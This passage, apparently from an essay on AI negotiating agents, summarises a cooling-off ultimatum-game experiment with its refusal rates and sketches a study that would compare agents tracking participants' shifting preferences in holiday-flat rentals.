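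*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) tested a waiting period, though on a different decision, in an online ultimatum game with 1,250 participants. The proposer could split ten units evenly or keep eight. The other player accepted or refused, and 24 hours later got an unexpected chance to reconsider. In one version each unit was worth one euro in cash, and in the other it was a lottery ticket for prizes of €500, worth one euro on average.

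| Payment | People offered two units | Refused at first | Refused after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 31 (27.7%) | 23 (20.5%) |
| Cash | 94 | 40 (42.6%) | 37 (39.4%) |

The drop was statistically significant only with lottery tickets, which Oechssler and colleagues used to imitate high stakes. They conclude that people cool off when enough is at stake. However, everyone had to wait a day, so the experiment can't show whether the delay mattered or whether people would have changed their answers if asked again immediately.

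The people who changed their minds in this game had refused a poor offer out of anger, and waiting made them more willing to take it. A tenant about to sign may instead be too keen on a flat they have just accepted. In the job-choice experiments such a shift disappeared within a week, so waiting might help. But attachment can also grow with time, as it did in the ownership experiments, so waiting may make the tenant even keener. The landlord may also let the flat to someone else meanwhile.

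### A study that could compare the designs

A useful study would need real people who receive what they negotiate for. They could bargain over a weekend stay in a holiday flat, to be taken two months later, paying from a budget and keeping whatever they don't spend. The rent, a lift and a balcony would be negotiable. The researchers would describe every flat fully at the start, so that participants couldn't learn anything new from later offers.

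The landlord would be a program. Its early offers would all include a lift for half the participants and a balcony for the rest. Participants would know that the sequence had been chosen by lottery, so they would have no reason to infer anything from it. Everyone would end up choosing from the same flats. Another group would rate the flats at the same times without receiving any offers, to show how much ratings change by themselves.

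The study would also randomly assign each participant one of several agents. One would keep the utility function from the first interview, another would track drift in the participant's preferences, and a third would ask about those preferences again before the final deal. A fourth would rely on the first interview but add written limits, plain summaries and a three-day wait.

The researchers would measure valuations before the talks, at signing and six weeks later. The last measurement would still come before the weekend, so the stay couldn't affect the answers. To give those answers consequences, the researchers would let a few participants, chosen by lot, switch flats. Half of the participants would skip the first measurement, except for the brief interview that every agent needs, to test whether the extra questions influenced later answers.

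Satisfaction scores would be a poor substitute for valuations. In Anthropic's project, users whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. The study should instead score every deal by the valuations from all three dates, because an agent that tracks drift could score higher than one that doesn't at signing but lower six weeks later, and a single score would hide this.

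The study would have to be large. If early offers shift valuations by 0.4 standard deviations, about the size of the corrected effect of choosing, then roughly 100 people per offer sequence would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Showing that one agent shifts valuations half as much as another would take nearly 800 people for each combination of agent and sequence, or about 3,100 to compare two agents.
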